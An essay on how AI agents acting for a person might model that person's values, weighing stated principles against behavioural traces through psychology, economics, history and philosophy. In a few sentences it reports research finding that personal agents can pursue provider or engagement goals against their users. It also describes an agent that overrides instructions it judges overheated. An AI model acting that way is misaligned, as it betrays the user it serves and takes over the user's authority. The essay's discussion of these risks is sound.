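# Self-presentation and behavioral traces as evidence of what a person values

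## The two kinds of evidence and what a value model is for

Self-presentation and behavioral traces are two kinds of evidence about what a person values. Self-presentation is what a person says or shows about themselves to an audience, even if the only audience is themselves. Examples include a memoir, a profile, a principle stated over dinner, and a resolution taped above a desk. A behavioral trace is a record of what a person did that wasn't made to describe them, such as a purchase history or a list of searches. The two often disagree. Which one to trust is an old problem in psychology and economics, and now a practical one for anyone who builds software that acts on a person's behalf.

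An agent is a person or thing that acts for somebody else, called the principal. Lawyers and guardians are agents, and so is a growing amount of consumer software. OpenAI says its Dots agent can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, when the company opened Dots to more users, that these assistants can also act proactively. Parvez (2026) noted in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can access a user's emails, logins and calendar events. Some users also connect financial accounts and purchase histories, and delegate choices as important as insurance, according to *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on whether personal agents serve their users' economic interests.

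### Why an agent needs a value model

An instruction such as "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Friday" does not settle the hour, the price, the number of stops or whether an extra €80 is worth two more hours of sleep. Asking about each of these would leave the principal with most of the work, so an agent has to guess how the principal would trade one thing against another. It bases the guess on a value model, which is a representation of what one person values, used to predict that person's decisions or make decisions for them. A value model may be a paragraph of text, a table of weights, or implicit in the parameters of a neural network.

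*Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of memory in ChatGPT, describes a deployed system related to a value model. A background process reads a user's past conversations and writes a running summary, which the user can inspect and correct. OpenAI sorts what it hopes to capture into instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal preferences or constraints ("I'm vegetarian") and implicit preferences, such as wanting local suggestions because one lives near San Francisco. Knowing that a user is vegetarian is enough to plan a dinner, but not to choose a pair of shoes. Someone who avoids meat for their health may be happy with leather, while someone who avoids it for the sake of animals probably isn't. The value behind the preference does carry over to the new choice, and an agent that works across many parts of a person's life faces new choices all the time.

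A value model also has to help an agent judge when to stop and ask, because an agent can be right about what somebody likes and still lack grounds to spend their money. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) examines this with a simulated shopping agent. The prompt tells the agent that the user has delegated the purchase, wants it completed and does not want interruptions unless they are truly necessary. The agent also sees the user's history, the current request and how the price compares with the user's limit. In one version, a second, cheaper model reads only the user's known concern and the product information, and judges whether there is positive evidence that the product resolves the concern. If there is not, the agent may at most ask for confirmation.

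An agent needs a good value model to act well on someone's behalf, but even an accurate model doesn't guarantee loyalty. A competent agent may pursue its provider's commercial goals, or engagement (the clicks, replies and viewing time that a platform logs), at the user's expense. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) raises this risk in discussing why people hesitate to delegate. *Et Tu, Brute?* tested language models under fourteen conditions, ranging from no information about the user to the full profile and inbox, and found that an agent can become misaligned even when it is prompted to act in the user's best interest.

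### Values, preferences, habits and moods

A value, such as honesty or security, is something a person considers important across many situations and uses to judge options. A preference is narrower, because it ranks one option over another in a particular choice. It is a stated preference if the person reports it in words or ratings, and a revealed preference if an observer infers it from what the person chose.

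The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose work supplies the standard list of human values, writes in *Understanding values* (2022) that values go beyond specific actions and situations, serve as standards for judging, and have an order of importance that characterizes the person. Almost any action bears on several values at once, so the trade-off among competing values guides conduct. He adds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when a choice sets one cherished value against another. A person's account of their values may therefore rest on a few memorable conflicts, while their log mostly covers the ordinary days in between.

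Habits and moods also make the log harder to interpret. A habit is behavior that a familiar setting triggers with little deliberation, and a mood is a passing feeling that influences choices for an hour or a day. Someone may buy the same sandwich every weekday because they like it best, because the shop is on the way, or because they liked it best four years ago. The purchase history looks the same in each case. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, treats fitting an agent to its user's habits as a way to reduce supervision, provided that the agent stays responsive to changing goals. That seems fine for sandwiches. For larger matters, responding to changing goals is more important than fitting habits, since a routine can outlast the reason for it.

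### The Schwartz values and how researchers measure them

Schwartz's original theory names ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighboring values are compatible, so one act can serve both, and opposite values conflict. For instance, benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) lie opposite power and achievement, and self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. The circle is a continuum, so researchers can divide it as finely as they need to. When later research showed that people reliably tell some nineteen values apart, Schwartz and his collaborators divided it more finely, splitting benevolence, for example, into dependability and caring.

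Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, compares the four questionnaires he developed. In the oldest, people rate abstract terms, such as "equality" or "wealth", as guides in their lives. This assumes that people have put their values into words and can report them. The Portrait Values Questionnaires (PVQ), which assume less, describe a person ("It is important to her never to annoy anyone", for conformity) and ask how similar the respondent is to that person.

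| Questionnaire | Items | Time most people need | What respondents judge | Average reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 10–20 minutes | Abstract terms | 0.61 |
| PVQ21 | 21 | 2–5 minutes | Short portraits | 0.57 |
| PVQ40 | 40 | 4–8 minutes | Short portraits | 0.64 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 4–8 minutes | One-sentence portraits | 0.77 for ten values, 0.72 for nineteen |

Because trade-offs are what guide action, researchers usually want priorities rather than raw ratings. A common method is to take a respondent's average rating on the items for one value and subtract their average over all the items:

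priority of a value = mean rating of its items − mean rating of all items

A respondent who gives everything a 5 thus has no priorities at all on this measure, however warmly they feel about each value.

The reliability figure is Cronbach's alpha, which rises toward 1 as answers to the items for a value correlate more strongly. On the usual reading, an alpha of 0.57 means that over 40 percent of the variation in scores is noise from the particular items. Some of that noise comes from covering a broad value with two or three questions. The European Social Survey uses the PVQ21, and its national samples exceed a thousand people, so much of the noise averages out. It does not average out in a value model of one person, so an agent that gave its principal the five-minute form would get real but rather imprecise information about that person's values.

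All four questionnaires are also self-reports. In *Beyond stone and timber*, a study of how people see historic buildings, one PVQ21 item for power describes people who want to be in charge and tell others what to do, and not everyone will admit to being like that. When researchers test whether they can infer someone's values from a log, they often check the results against questionnaires like these, so the test still relies on what the person said.

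### Identity claims and behavioral residue

The distinction between the two kinds of evidence owes much to a study of rooms by the personality psychologist Sam Gosling. In Smithsonian's *How to Be a Snoop*, Gosling said his graduate adviser was frustrated that their field mostly studied what people say they do. Following people around all day was impractical, but some of what people do leaves traces, and Gosling reasoned that these should accumulate in the places where people spend their time.

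In *A room with a cue* (2002), Gosling and colleagues distinguished two ways a room comes to reflect its occupant. An identity claim is something the occupant displays to be seen a certain way, such as a poster. Behavioral residue is what the occupant's conduct leaves behind without that purpose, such as the cracked spine of a book read many times. In two studies, observers rated occupants' personalities from their offices or bedrooms alone. The researchers compared these ratings with the occupants' self-ratings, ratings by people who knew them, and the physical features of the rooms.

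Independent observers of the same room formed similar impressions of its occupant. These impressions were somewhat accurate, though how accurate depended on the trait and the kind of room. The observers relied on cues that were in fact associated with the traits they were judging. Agreement and accuracy were generally higher than in "zero-acquaintance" research, in which people judge strangers they have never interacted with.

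The observers judged personality traits, which are related to values but distinct from them, since a tidy person may not think tidiness important. The study measured accuracy by how well observers' judgments agreed with what occupants and their acquaintances said, so it cannot show that residue is more accurate than testimony. Observers also saw posters and worn books together, so their accuracy cannot be attributed to residue alone. Stereotypes about sex and race accounted for part of both the observers' agreement with one another and their accuracy, which suggests that they sometimes guessed what sort of person lived there and inferred other traits from that guess. Software that reads a purchase history could do the same, and be right about most people of a type but wrong about its principal.

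### A difference of degree

In a 2009 interview with Big Think, Gosling said that he interprets a bookshelf by looking at what the objects are, what state they are in and where they are kept. Learned books in the living room and trashy ones in the bedroom, where the owner does the reading, suggest that the learned ones are there for visitors. But he also thinks most displays are honest, because people generally want others to know them and because a room is hard to fake. Anyone can alphabetize their books once, but keeping them in order means putting every book back in its place for years, and a messy person won't notice when one is out of line. A display that takes this much upkeep is therefore also residue, a trace of the owner's repeated behavior.

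So self-presentation and traces differ in degree. To place a piece of evidence between them, it helps to ask who the audience was, how deliberate the act was, and how free the person was to do otherwise. The table gives typical answers for eight common sources.

| Evidence | Audience | Deliberateness | Freedom to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoir | Strangers, relatives, the writer | High; months of drafting | High, within what relatives and publishers will bear |
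| Public post | Followers, perhaps an employer | Mixed; some posts are impulsive | Free to keep silent, less free to say unpopular things |
| Stated principle | Whoever is listening | From long reflection to a passing remark | Low in a job interview, high among friends |
| Diary | The writer | Moderate; little revision | High |
| Private message | One known person | Often low | Depends on the relationship |
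| Search log | Usually nobody | Deliberate as a request, not as a description | High, unless the search was for work |
| Purchase | Nobody, or whoever will see the item | From habit to weeks of thought | Depends on income, prices and stock |
| Screen recording | Nobody, if the person forgets it is running | Everything from reflexes to careful drafting | Changes by the minute |

Several of these sources provide both kinds of evidence. The words of a private message are self-presentation to one reader, but the record of whom a person writes to and how quickly they answer is a trace. A watch bought to impress clients is both a purchase and an identity claim. A screen recording can capture somebody composing a public post, including the sentences they deleted. Deliberateness doesn't count against a source. A considered account, meaning what a person says they value after reflection, is deliberate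 by definition, and the reflection may be what makes it worth hearing.

It is easy to overlook whether a person was free to act differently, because an unobserved act seems to show what they really value. For example, taking the only bus to work doesn't show how someone feels about buses.

### Ana's case

Ana, an invented principal, writes in her memoir that family comes before money. Her log shows that she accepted eight of ten weekend shifts. Her agent must now answer an offer of another shift.

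The memoir seems to point to declining and the log to accepting, but both had an audience. The memoir is a deliberate statement to a wide audience, with room for polish, and each acceptance in the log was a reply to an employer. The record doesn't show whether Ana could comfortably have refused.

The two sources may not conflict. In Schwartz's terms, putting family first looks like benevolence, but money is harder to place. A person may want it for the control that wealth brings, which is power and lies opposite benevolence on Schwartz's circle, or for a safe place to live, which is security. If they want it to pay for a child's schooling, taking the shifts is itself an expression of benevolence. The log doesn't show what Ana's wages were for. Her two refusals may be better evidence of her priorities than the eight acceptances if they fell on a birthday and a school play. The agent can use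 Bayes' rule to calculate how far eight acceptances out of ten should change its view of her values, but it must first assume how often someone who does put family first would accept such shifts.

The agent can accept, decline or ask. If it accepts wrongly, Ana loses a weekend with her family or has to back out of a commitment she never made. If it declines wrongly, she loses the pay and perhaps the next offer. Asking takes a moment of her attention, but she may lose the shift if she doesn't see the question in time.

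## The case for trusting what a person does

On this view, an agent should model its principal's values mainly from what the principal does, and should trust conduct over statements when they conflict. The case has four premises. Choosing one thing means giving up others, which merely claiming to value it does not require. It is hard for people to flatter themselves in records they keep for other purposes. People cannot put much of what they want into words. And they weigh many considerations at once when they act, but usually mention only one when they say what they value.

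Sacrifices help distinguish people who hold a value from people who only want to appear to hold it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of people who put family before money say they do, and that 80 percent of everyone else says the same. An agent that starts with a 50 percent estimate that Ana puts family first should raise it only to 53 percent when it reads the claim in her memoir. Now suppose that 60 percent of the family-first group would turn down a well-paid weekend shift, compared with 20 percent of the others. If Ana turns one down, the agent should move from 50 to 75 percent, because people who care more about the money rarely give it up. By the same reasoning, a click may be no better evidence than a remark, since it takes almost no effort.

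Even when people aren't trying to impress anyone, they can find it hard to put their preferences into words. Most people can pick out a comfortable armchair in a minute but would struggle to describe it to somebody who had to buy it for them. In a lottery experiment in Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show* (2026), an AI agent predicted people's later choices slightly better from their earlier choices than from their written instructions.

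Schwartz's observation that almost any action bears on several values favors conduct as evidence of how people weigh many things at once. A questionnaire covers security in one item and stimulation in another. Someone booking a holiday has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, at real prices, while also allowing for the length of the flight and what the children will put up with. That trade-off is more useful to an agent that books holidays than two separate ratings.

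### Samuelson's revealed preference

Economists gave this view its most exact form. They had long explained purchases by supposing that consumers maximize utility, a measure of satisfaction that nobody could observe. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that even theorists who had given up the notion still relied on "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed starting from purchases alone. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, the older models use preference to explain choice, while revealed preference theory starts from choice and treats a preference ordering as a formal way to represent it.

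The theory needs choices to be consistent. Suppose a person buys bundle A at a time when they could have afforded a different bundle, B. Then they should never buy B when they could afford A. Economists now call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. If the person buys A at prices p₁ and B at prices p₂, the condition is:

if cost of A at p₁ ≥ cost of B at p₁, then cost of A at p₂ > cost of B at p₂

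Suppose someone spends €50 a week on café lunches and paperbacks. In week one a lunch costs €10 and a book costs €5, and in week two the prices swap.

| Bundle | Cost in week one | Cost in week two |
|---|---|---|
| A: 4 lunches, 2 books | €50 | €40 |
| B: 2 lunches, 4 books | €40 | €50 |
| C: 6 lunches, 2 books | €70 | €50 |

In week one the shopper buys A, although B costs €10 less, so an observer concludes that they prefer A to B. If they buy B in week two, when A is cheaper, they violate the condition, because they have now passed over each bundle for the other. If they buy C instead, they don't violate it. They couldn't afford C in week one, so the first purchase is no evidence about C, and the second shows only that they prefer C to A.

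An observer can run this check on a purchase history without asking the shopper anything, and the history can fail it. Samuelson's theory is therefore more informative than the doctrine in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that desire motivates all human action and that we can therefore deduce people's desires from what they do, because no purchase could count against that doctrine. Samuelson also thought that economics lost nothing by the change. In a later paper that Stanley Wong quotes, he wrote that his starting point led to a theory with all the elements of the earlier analysis.

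From two weeks of shopping, though, an agent gets a ranking of only three bundles out of dozens. If the shopper violates the condition, the purchases don't show whether the shopper's tastes changed or they had enough lunches last week. Some preferences never lead to a choice. *Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) gives the example of preferring one season to another. Nobody chooses the season, but the preference would matter to an agent picking dates for a trip.

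### Witnesses in spite of themselves

Historians came to trust traces for a different reason: they can't question the dead. In *Principles of History*, the nineteenth-century German historian Johann Gustav Droysen divided historical material into three classes. Remains are whatever survives directly from the period, such as roads, laws and business papers. Sources are accounts people passed on so that others would remember. Monuments, such as inscriptions and medals, combine the two. Ernst Bernheim's textbook of historical method (1889) reduced the scheme to remains and tradition.

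In *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, which he was writing in occupied France in 1942, Marc Bloch sorted historical evidence by whether the people who left it intended it as testimony. Herodotus's testimony is voluntary, since he says he is writing so that great deeds will not be forgotten. The Egyptians who put guides to the afterlife in tombs meant them for the dead person's soul and the gods, and a lake dweller who threw kitchen waste into the water only wanted a clean hut. Bloch called such people witnesses in spite of themselves, and thought that historians had relied on them more as research advanced. He noted that almost all economic history depends on them.

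Bloch thought some of these records were dishonest. Forged papal bulls are common, and many business letters contain lies. But whoever forged a bull wanted to deceive a bishop, not a historian eight centuries later. An agent reading old receipts has a similar advantage if the principal kept them for the tax office and not for the agent.

His second argument applies even to people who are entirely sincere. Medieval chroniclers wrote much more about the wars of barons than about religious life, and a historian who had only their chronicles would inherit their sense of what mattered. Traces help correct for what people leave out because it seems too obvious to mention. Somebody who drives their mother to the clinic every Thursday may never think to list it as evidence of what they value, but it will be in their calendar. *Marwick on Witting and Unwitting Testimony* makes a related point about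 what the writer of a document takes for granted.

Droysen was more cautious about how much historical remains can establish. He wrote that they let a historian settle even very small facts with certainty, but that they are accidental and scattered fragments. Ana's log has the same strength and weakness. An agent can be sure from it that she worked on a given Saturday, but not know what she would have done with the day off.

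### Worn tiles and dog tracks

In *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), the standard social science work on traces, Webb, Campbell and colleagues complained that most research in their field depended on interviews and questionnaires, which "intrude as a foreign element" into the setting they are meant to describe and create attitudes as well as measure them. Someone who has never thought about a policy will often give an opinion when an interviewer asks for one.

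Their alternatives included floor wear at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, which had to replace the tiles around its exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. One investigator estimated how much whisky people drank in an officially dry town by counting the empty bottles in their trash. *Unobtrusive Measures for Media Research* (Araujo and Neijens, 2021) explains that the worn tiles show erosion and the bottles show accretion, and that the websites people visit and the things they buy online now provide digital traces of the same general kind.

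*Unobtrusive Measures* illustrates how strong such evidence can be with a borrowed remark that anybody would believe a dog's tracks in the mud over a hundred sworn witnesses who say no dog went by. The tracks do seem to be better evidence of whether a dog went by, but they don't help much in working out what it wanted, and a value model is mostly about what somebody wants. Webb and colleagues thought physical traces were best suited to measuring things like frequency and attendance. They didn't want to abandon the interview, and objected mainly to researchers using it alone. Their book therefore supports using traces to check testimony more than it supports using them to replace it.

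### General User Models

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that puts the view into practice. The software infers plain-language propositions about one person from whatever it observes, which in the main version is the person's screen, and gives each proposition a confidence score. Together, these propositions form a general user model.

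The software takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a model that can read images describes what was on the screen and what the user did. An audit step tries to filter out anything the user would not expect the system to keep, such as a bank password. A language model then explains what the description suggests about the user, writes a proposition, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. When the paper's first author kept switching between a draft and an ice cream video, the model proposed that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6.

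Next, the system looks for earlier propositions on the same subject. It scores them by the words they share with the new one, and discounts older ones:

adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−2 × decay × age in days)

The language model sets each proposition's decay based on an estimate of how quickly the proposition will go stale. With a decay of 0.1, a proposition keeps 82 percent of its relevance after a day and 25 percent after a week. This makes sense for tracking what someone is working on, but a value should still count after a month without new evidence of it. An agent looking for values would do better with this discount turned off, which the software allows.

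Finally, the language model compares the old and new propositions, along with the observations behind them, and writes a revised version. After the author sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the revised proposition was that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10, up from 6 for each of the two earlier propositions. The model raises its confidence when it judges that the evidence has become stronger, without using a fixed formula, and can lower it when observations conflict.

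Gumbo, an assistant that the researchers built on top of this, uses the propositions to decide when to offer help. It estimates the probability P that the user would value a suggestion, the benefit B if so, the cost F of an unwanted interruption and the cost M of missing a useful one. Interrupting has the higher expected utility when P × B − (1 − P) × F > −P × M, which rearranges to:

P > F / (B + F + M)

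If B is 5, F is 4 and M is 1, Gumbo should speak up when P is above 0.4. But it estimates all four quantities from the same propositions, so a mistake about the user can distort P as well as B, F and M.

If a user gives a suggestion a thumbs down, Gumbo records the dislike as one more observation, with no special authority. But users can also edit or delete propositions directly, so they can overrule what the system inferred from their behavior.

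### How well the propositions hold up

In the first test, 18 people each fed their last 200 primary-inbox emails into the system and judged a sample of its propositions. They rated 76 percent as accurate. A version without retrieval or revision scored 74 percent, and one with revision alone scored 73 percent. The differences among the three were not statistically significant. But participants preferred the full system's propositions when they compared them side by side.

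The researchers also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the system's confidence in a proposition and the truth (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and always answering "50 percent" would score 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for the version with revision but no retrieval. That is a large improvement, but assigning 76 percent to every proposition would have scored about 0.18. The highest confidence rating was more useful, since participants judged every proposition rated 10 to be accurate.

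Five people, all acquaintances of the researchers or of their acquaintances, then let Gumbo monitor their screens for five days. Accuracy was 79 percent, but the Brier score rose to 0.28, which is worse than always answering "50 percent". The errors came mostly from too little confidence in true propositions. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence in an agent, but it leads the agent to ask about things it already has right.

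Some of the system's inferences support the premise that people leave a lot unsaid. It inferred that one participant starts an outline for every new idea, and drafted one without being asked. Another enjoys planning trips, so Gumbo offered a few ideas for the honeymoon instead of a full itinerary. It also inferred from delivery emails that someone valued convenience and would pay for it. But many of the propositions were plain facts, such as where a person worked, and Shaikh and colleagues don't report accuracy for values separately. Their accuracy check, like much of Gosling's, also relied on self-report.

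The system made its worst mistake when it inferred from a phishing email, with fairly high confidence, that the recipient cared about the email's subject. Inboxes and screens full of advertisements are partly records of what other people did.

Knowing that the system is recording them can also change what people do. One participant wondered at first whether to be careful but stopped worrying after a day, while another stayed aware of Gumbo throughout. Bloch's lake dweller did not have to think about being recorded. If people come to expect their agents to learn from everything they do, some will start doing things for the agent to see, and their logs will become less trustworthy.

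### Sen's objection

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1973) raised the more basic problem that a choice shows a preference only if we already assume something about the person's beliefs, options and motives. For example, a vegetarian might buy soup without noticing the chicken stock, or a commuter might take the bus because it is the only option. People may also choose something out of habit or temptation, or because a platform ranks it highly.

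Motives are the most serious problem for inferring preferences from choices, because people sometimes follow a rule that goes against what they would like. In the prisoners' dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Suppose one suspect would love to go home but stays silent because informing seems wrong. An observer who infers preferences from choices alone would conclude that this suspect prefers prison to freedom.

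Good manners can even make a sensible person fail Samuelson's test. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will choose a small slice over a medium one. If the host then adds a large slice, the guest will take the medium. The guest has followed the same rule both times, but the choices look inconsistent because the first favors small over medium and the second favors medium over small.

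The best reply is that these assumptions are claims about the world, so more data can check them. An agent can see whether the vegetarian buys the soup again after reading the label, or which slice the guest takes when eating alone. Economists have worked on such problems for decades, and Crawford and De Rock (2013) survey their attempts to extend revealed preference methods and apply them to real data. For psychological measures, Araujo and Neijens pass on similar advice to explain why a trace should reflect one trait and rule out the others it might reflect. They note that different studies have counted words like "I" and "my" to measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and self-confidence.

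I find this reply convincing where the competing explanations predict different behavior.

If Ana takes shifts for the money, she should accept fewer of them when the pay drops. If she takes them because she finds it hard to refuse her manager, the pay should matter less than whether the manager asks in person. The agent could distinguish these motives using a long enough log, provided that both the pay and the way the manager asks varied. If the manager always asks in person and always offers the same rate, another eighty acceptances would not help the agent tell them apart.

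The agent could look further and perhaps find a message in which Ana told her sister she had wanted to say no. That might settle the question, but the agent would then be relying on Ana's own words.

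## The case for trusting a person's considered account

Suppose Ana's log were detailed enough to show that she accepted each of her eight shifts because she can't bear to disappoint her manager. That would explain her conduct, but she might not think pleasing her manager is important, and she might wish she minded less. People often act on motives they would rather not have, so knowing someone's motives isn't enough to know their values.

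Defenders of the considered account conclude that an agent should learn its principal's values mainly from what the principal says after reflection, even when the principal's behavior suggests different values. This view doesn't require people to describe their own behavior accurately. For example, someone who is bad at predicting how many shifts they will accept can still be the right person to say how many would be too many.

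### The unwilling addict

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes two kinds of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the first-order desire that moves a person to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, without wanting to act on it. This doctor has a second-order desire for the craving, but no second-order volition.

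Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same physical condition, each of whom takes the drug whenever the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates the addiction and tries everything to beat it. The "wanton" addict follows the strongest desire without caring which one it is. The willing addict is delighted with the addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

A willing addict and an unwilling addict could have identical records of drug purchases. An agent that ordered another dose would help the willing addict but betray the unwilling one, who has sided with the desire to abstain. A fuller log would help, since it might show that the unwilling addict had made clinic appointments and deleted a dealer's number. But if the agent only counted doses against appointments, it would find far more doses and conclude that the person values the drug more. To interpret the appointments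 correctly, it has to understand that people side with some of their desires against others.

Frankfurt allows for as much self-deception and conflict in second-order desires as in first-order ones, and says that people can form second-order volitions carelessly. So what somebody says they want to want is good evidence, but they can be wrong about it.

### Valuing and desiring

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order desire should have any special standing. He argued that it is just one more desire competing with the others, and the person might not care whether it prevails. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question arises, but Watson found it arbitrary to stop there. He thought people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not by inspecting their desires, and then want their desires to match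 the answer.

Watson therefore separated desiring something from valuing it, which means judging it good. He explained the difference with the standard model of a rational decision:

desirability of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

He associates Hume with the view that reason can estimate the probabilities and do the arithmetic but cannot set the values. He takes from Plato the view that reason also sets the values. On this second view, judging something good is itself a motive to pursue it, though appetites and emotions supply other motives that may conflict with that judgment.

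One of Gary Watson's examples in "Free Agency" is a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value on doing this, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. In other cases a person values something but wants it more than they think it is worth. Someone who scrolls through a feed on their phone until two in the morning on four nights out of five may think it deserves ten minutes. A model that inferred values from choices alone would rank the feed above sleep.

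But the agent can't correct for this by ignoring every craving. Watson points out that people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced their meals.

Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends they would put forward "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as making up a good and defensible life. He admits that few people have a worked-out plan of life, but thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they would defend.

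Conduct still matters on this account. If a value never inclined somebody to act, even in suitable circumstances, Watson would take that as evidence that they didn't hold it. Ana passes this test if she turned down her two shifts for her family's sake. If she had accepted all ten, and had never rearranged anything for her family when she was free to, her agent should doubt the memoir. But a person can pass the test without acting on the value most of the time, and on this point Watson's view differs from revealed preference.

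### Who decides what Ana stands for

A second argument is that people have special authority about their own minds, as philosophers often hold. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, describes several versions of this idea for beliefs. In one, from Alex Byrne, people find out what they believe by looking at the world and not at themselves. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window. Similarly, a person asked whether honesty matters will probably think about honesty rather than review the lies they have told. Their answer is partly a decision about where they stand. Watson calls a person's ends and principles their standpoint, and argues that they can reject some of these only from the standpoint of other ends and principles they hold.

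An agent has a reason to defer even to people who know themselves badly. Suppose a client tells her lawyer to settle a case, but he goes to trial because he has watched her fight every dispute for twenty years and decided that she is really a fighter. Even if he is right about her temperament, he is no longer acting for her.

The argument gives people no authority over facts, such as how often they cook or whether they enjoyed the last holiday, and it doesn't settle what to do when the same person gives conflicting instructions. The unwilling addict may tell the agent at noon never to order the drug and at midnight to order it at once. Watson would side with the cooler moment, but then somebody has to judge which moments are cool. An agent that dismisses every instruction it dislikes as overheated takes over the authority it was meant to respect. It is safer to let the principal decide in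 advance, as people do when they write down their wishes for medical care. Frankfurt's doctor might likewise arrange to be unable to get the drug if the craving came.

### Principles about the future

A stated principle can also be a commitment that the person has yet to carry out. Frankfurt thought the ability to want to be different from what one is was characteristic of human beings. A runner whose watch recorded two runs a week last month may plan four a week for next month, and the watch's record doesn't make the plan false. Ana may have written that family comes before money when she resolved to stop working weekends. Her eight acceptances would then reflect a habit she is trying to break. An agent that inferred her values from them would accept more shifts for her, and those would also go into the log.

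Some people aspire to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Someone who says they would love to be the kind of person who goes to the opera may want to have a taste for opera without wanting to attend, rather like Frankfurt's doctor, who wants to crave a drug without taking it. Other aspirations fade. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) discusses Flaubert's Emma Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor after a love affair ends and loses interest in charity when the next lover comes along. Arpaly thinks Emma was in love with the romance of morality more than with morality.

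Emma may have been quite sincere at the time, but sincerity alone isn't a good enough reason to set up a standing donation. Behavioral traces, such as having given something up for the poor or kept helping them through a bad month, would be better evidence. A person's past conduct can't prove a new commitment insincere, but what they do next can show whether they meant it. Whether serving such ideals leaves people better off is a question for experiments.

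### Huckleberry Finn

Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* is a well-known test of the view. Huck, a boy running away from an abusive home, travels by raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He thinks it over, finds no excuse, and paddles off to turn Jim in. But when he meets two slave hunters, he can't do it. He tells them the man on the raft is white and lets them think the man is his father, sick with smallpox. An agent that trusted Huck's stated principle would have turned Jim in.

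The philosopher Jonathan Bennett read the episode as Huck's sympathy overriding his morality. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves more credit. While he is with Jim, Huck keeps noticing things that show Jim to be a person just like himself, although he never reflects on them. At one point he surprises himself by apologizing to Jim. On her reading, when Huck can't betray Jim, he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person, which is the right moral reason, though Huck doesn't know that it is one. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*, call this inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgment, and it is inverse when the judgment is wrong and the action is right.

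If Arpaly is correct, people can care deeply about something without endorsing it on reflection, or even knowing that they care. She looks for such concern in what stirs a person's emotions, what they notice, and how much it takes to stop them from acting. These signs are better evidence than a single act. Goebbels recorded attacks of compassion for the Nazis' victims, which he attributed to weakness and overcame easily. Arpaly imagines him giving in once, when tired, and letting a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. This would be the right thing to do but would show very little concern, whereas Huck doesn't have to be tired to help Jim. She also warns that a professor may chat in the hallway only because he is on leave and has the time. Her argument therefore counts against relying on professed principles, but it doesn't support inferring values directly from a log of behavior.

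Frankfurt could reply that judging an act right is different from wanting that judgment to move you. He says second-order volitions need no moral basis. If Huck wanted his loyalty to win, he ended up with the will he wanted. That reading fits Twain's text poorly, because Huck tries to brace himself to tell the truth and then scolds himself for lacking "the spunk of a rabbit".

Watson could reply that the rule about property isn't one of Huck's values. He holds that an upbringing can leave people with attitudes that they express in moral language and feel guilty about violating, but that don't reflect their own judgment. His example is someone raised to think divorce is always wrong, who is averse to it but sees no reason to stay married. But Huck does see a reason to turn Jim in. To use this reply, Watson would have to require reflection that can question the upbringing, and reflecting in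 a cool moment doesn't guarantee that.

Holton's *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* supports the view better by disputing that Huck had a settled judgment about what was right. Huck had promised Jim not to tell, even if people despised him for it. In the version Twain prepared for a reading tour in the 1890s, Huck adds on his way to betray Jim that he can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. He later complains that his conscience would have kept him awake whichever he had done. On this reading, Huck was torn, and an agent that handed Jim over would have acted on one thing Huck said and ignored another.

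Arpaly has answered that it doesn't matter whether she reads Twain correctly. Holton grants that somebody could act for a moral reason without being aware of it, but he expects this to be rare, because people like to think well of themselves and would usually notice. He finds none of Arpaly and Schroeder's other examples convincing. Oskar Schindler, for instance, seems to have known very well why he was saving his workers.

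Arpaly describes a student who preaches selfishness with a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* in hand but loses sleep helping his classmates. An agent that took his philosophy literally would turn the classmates away.

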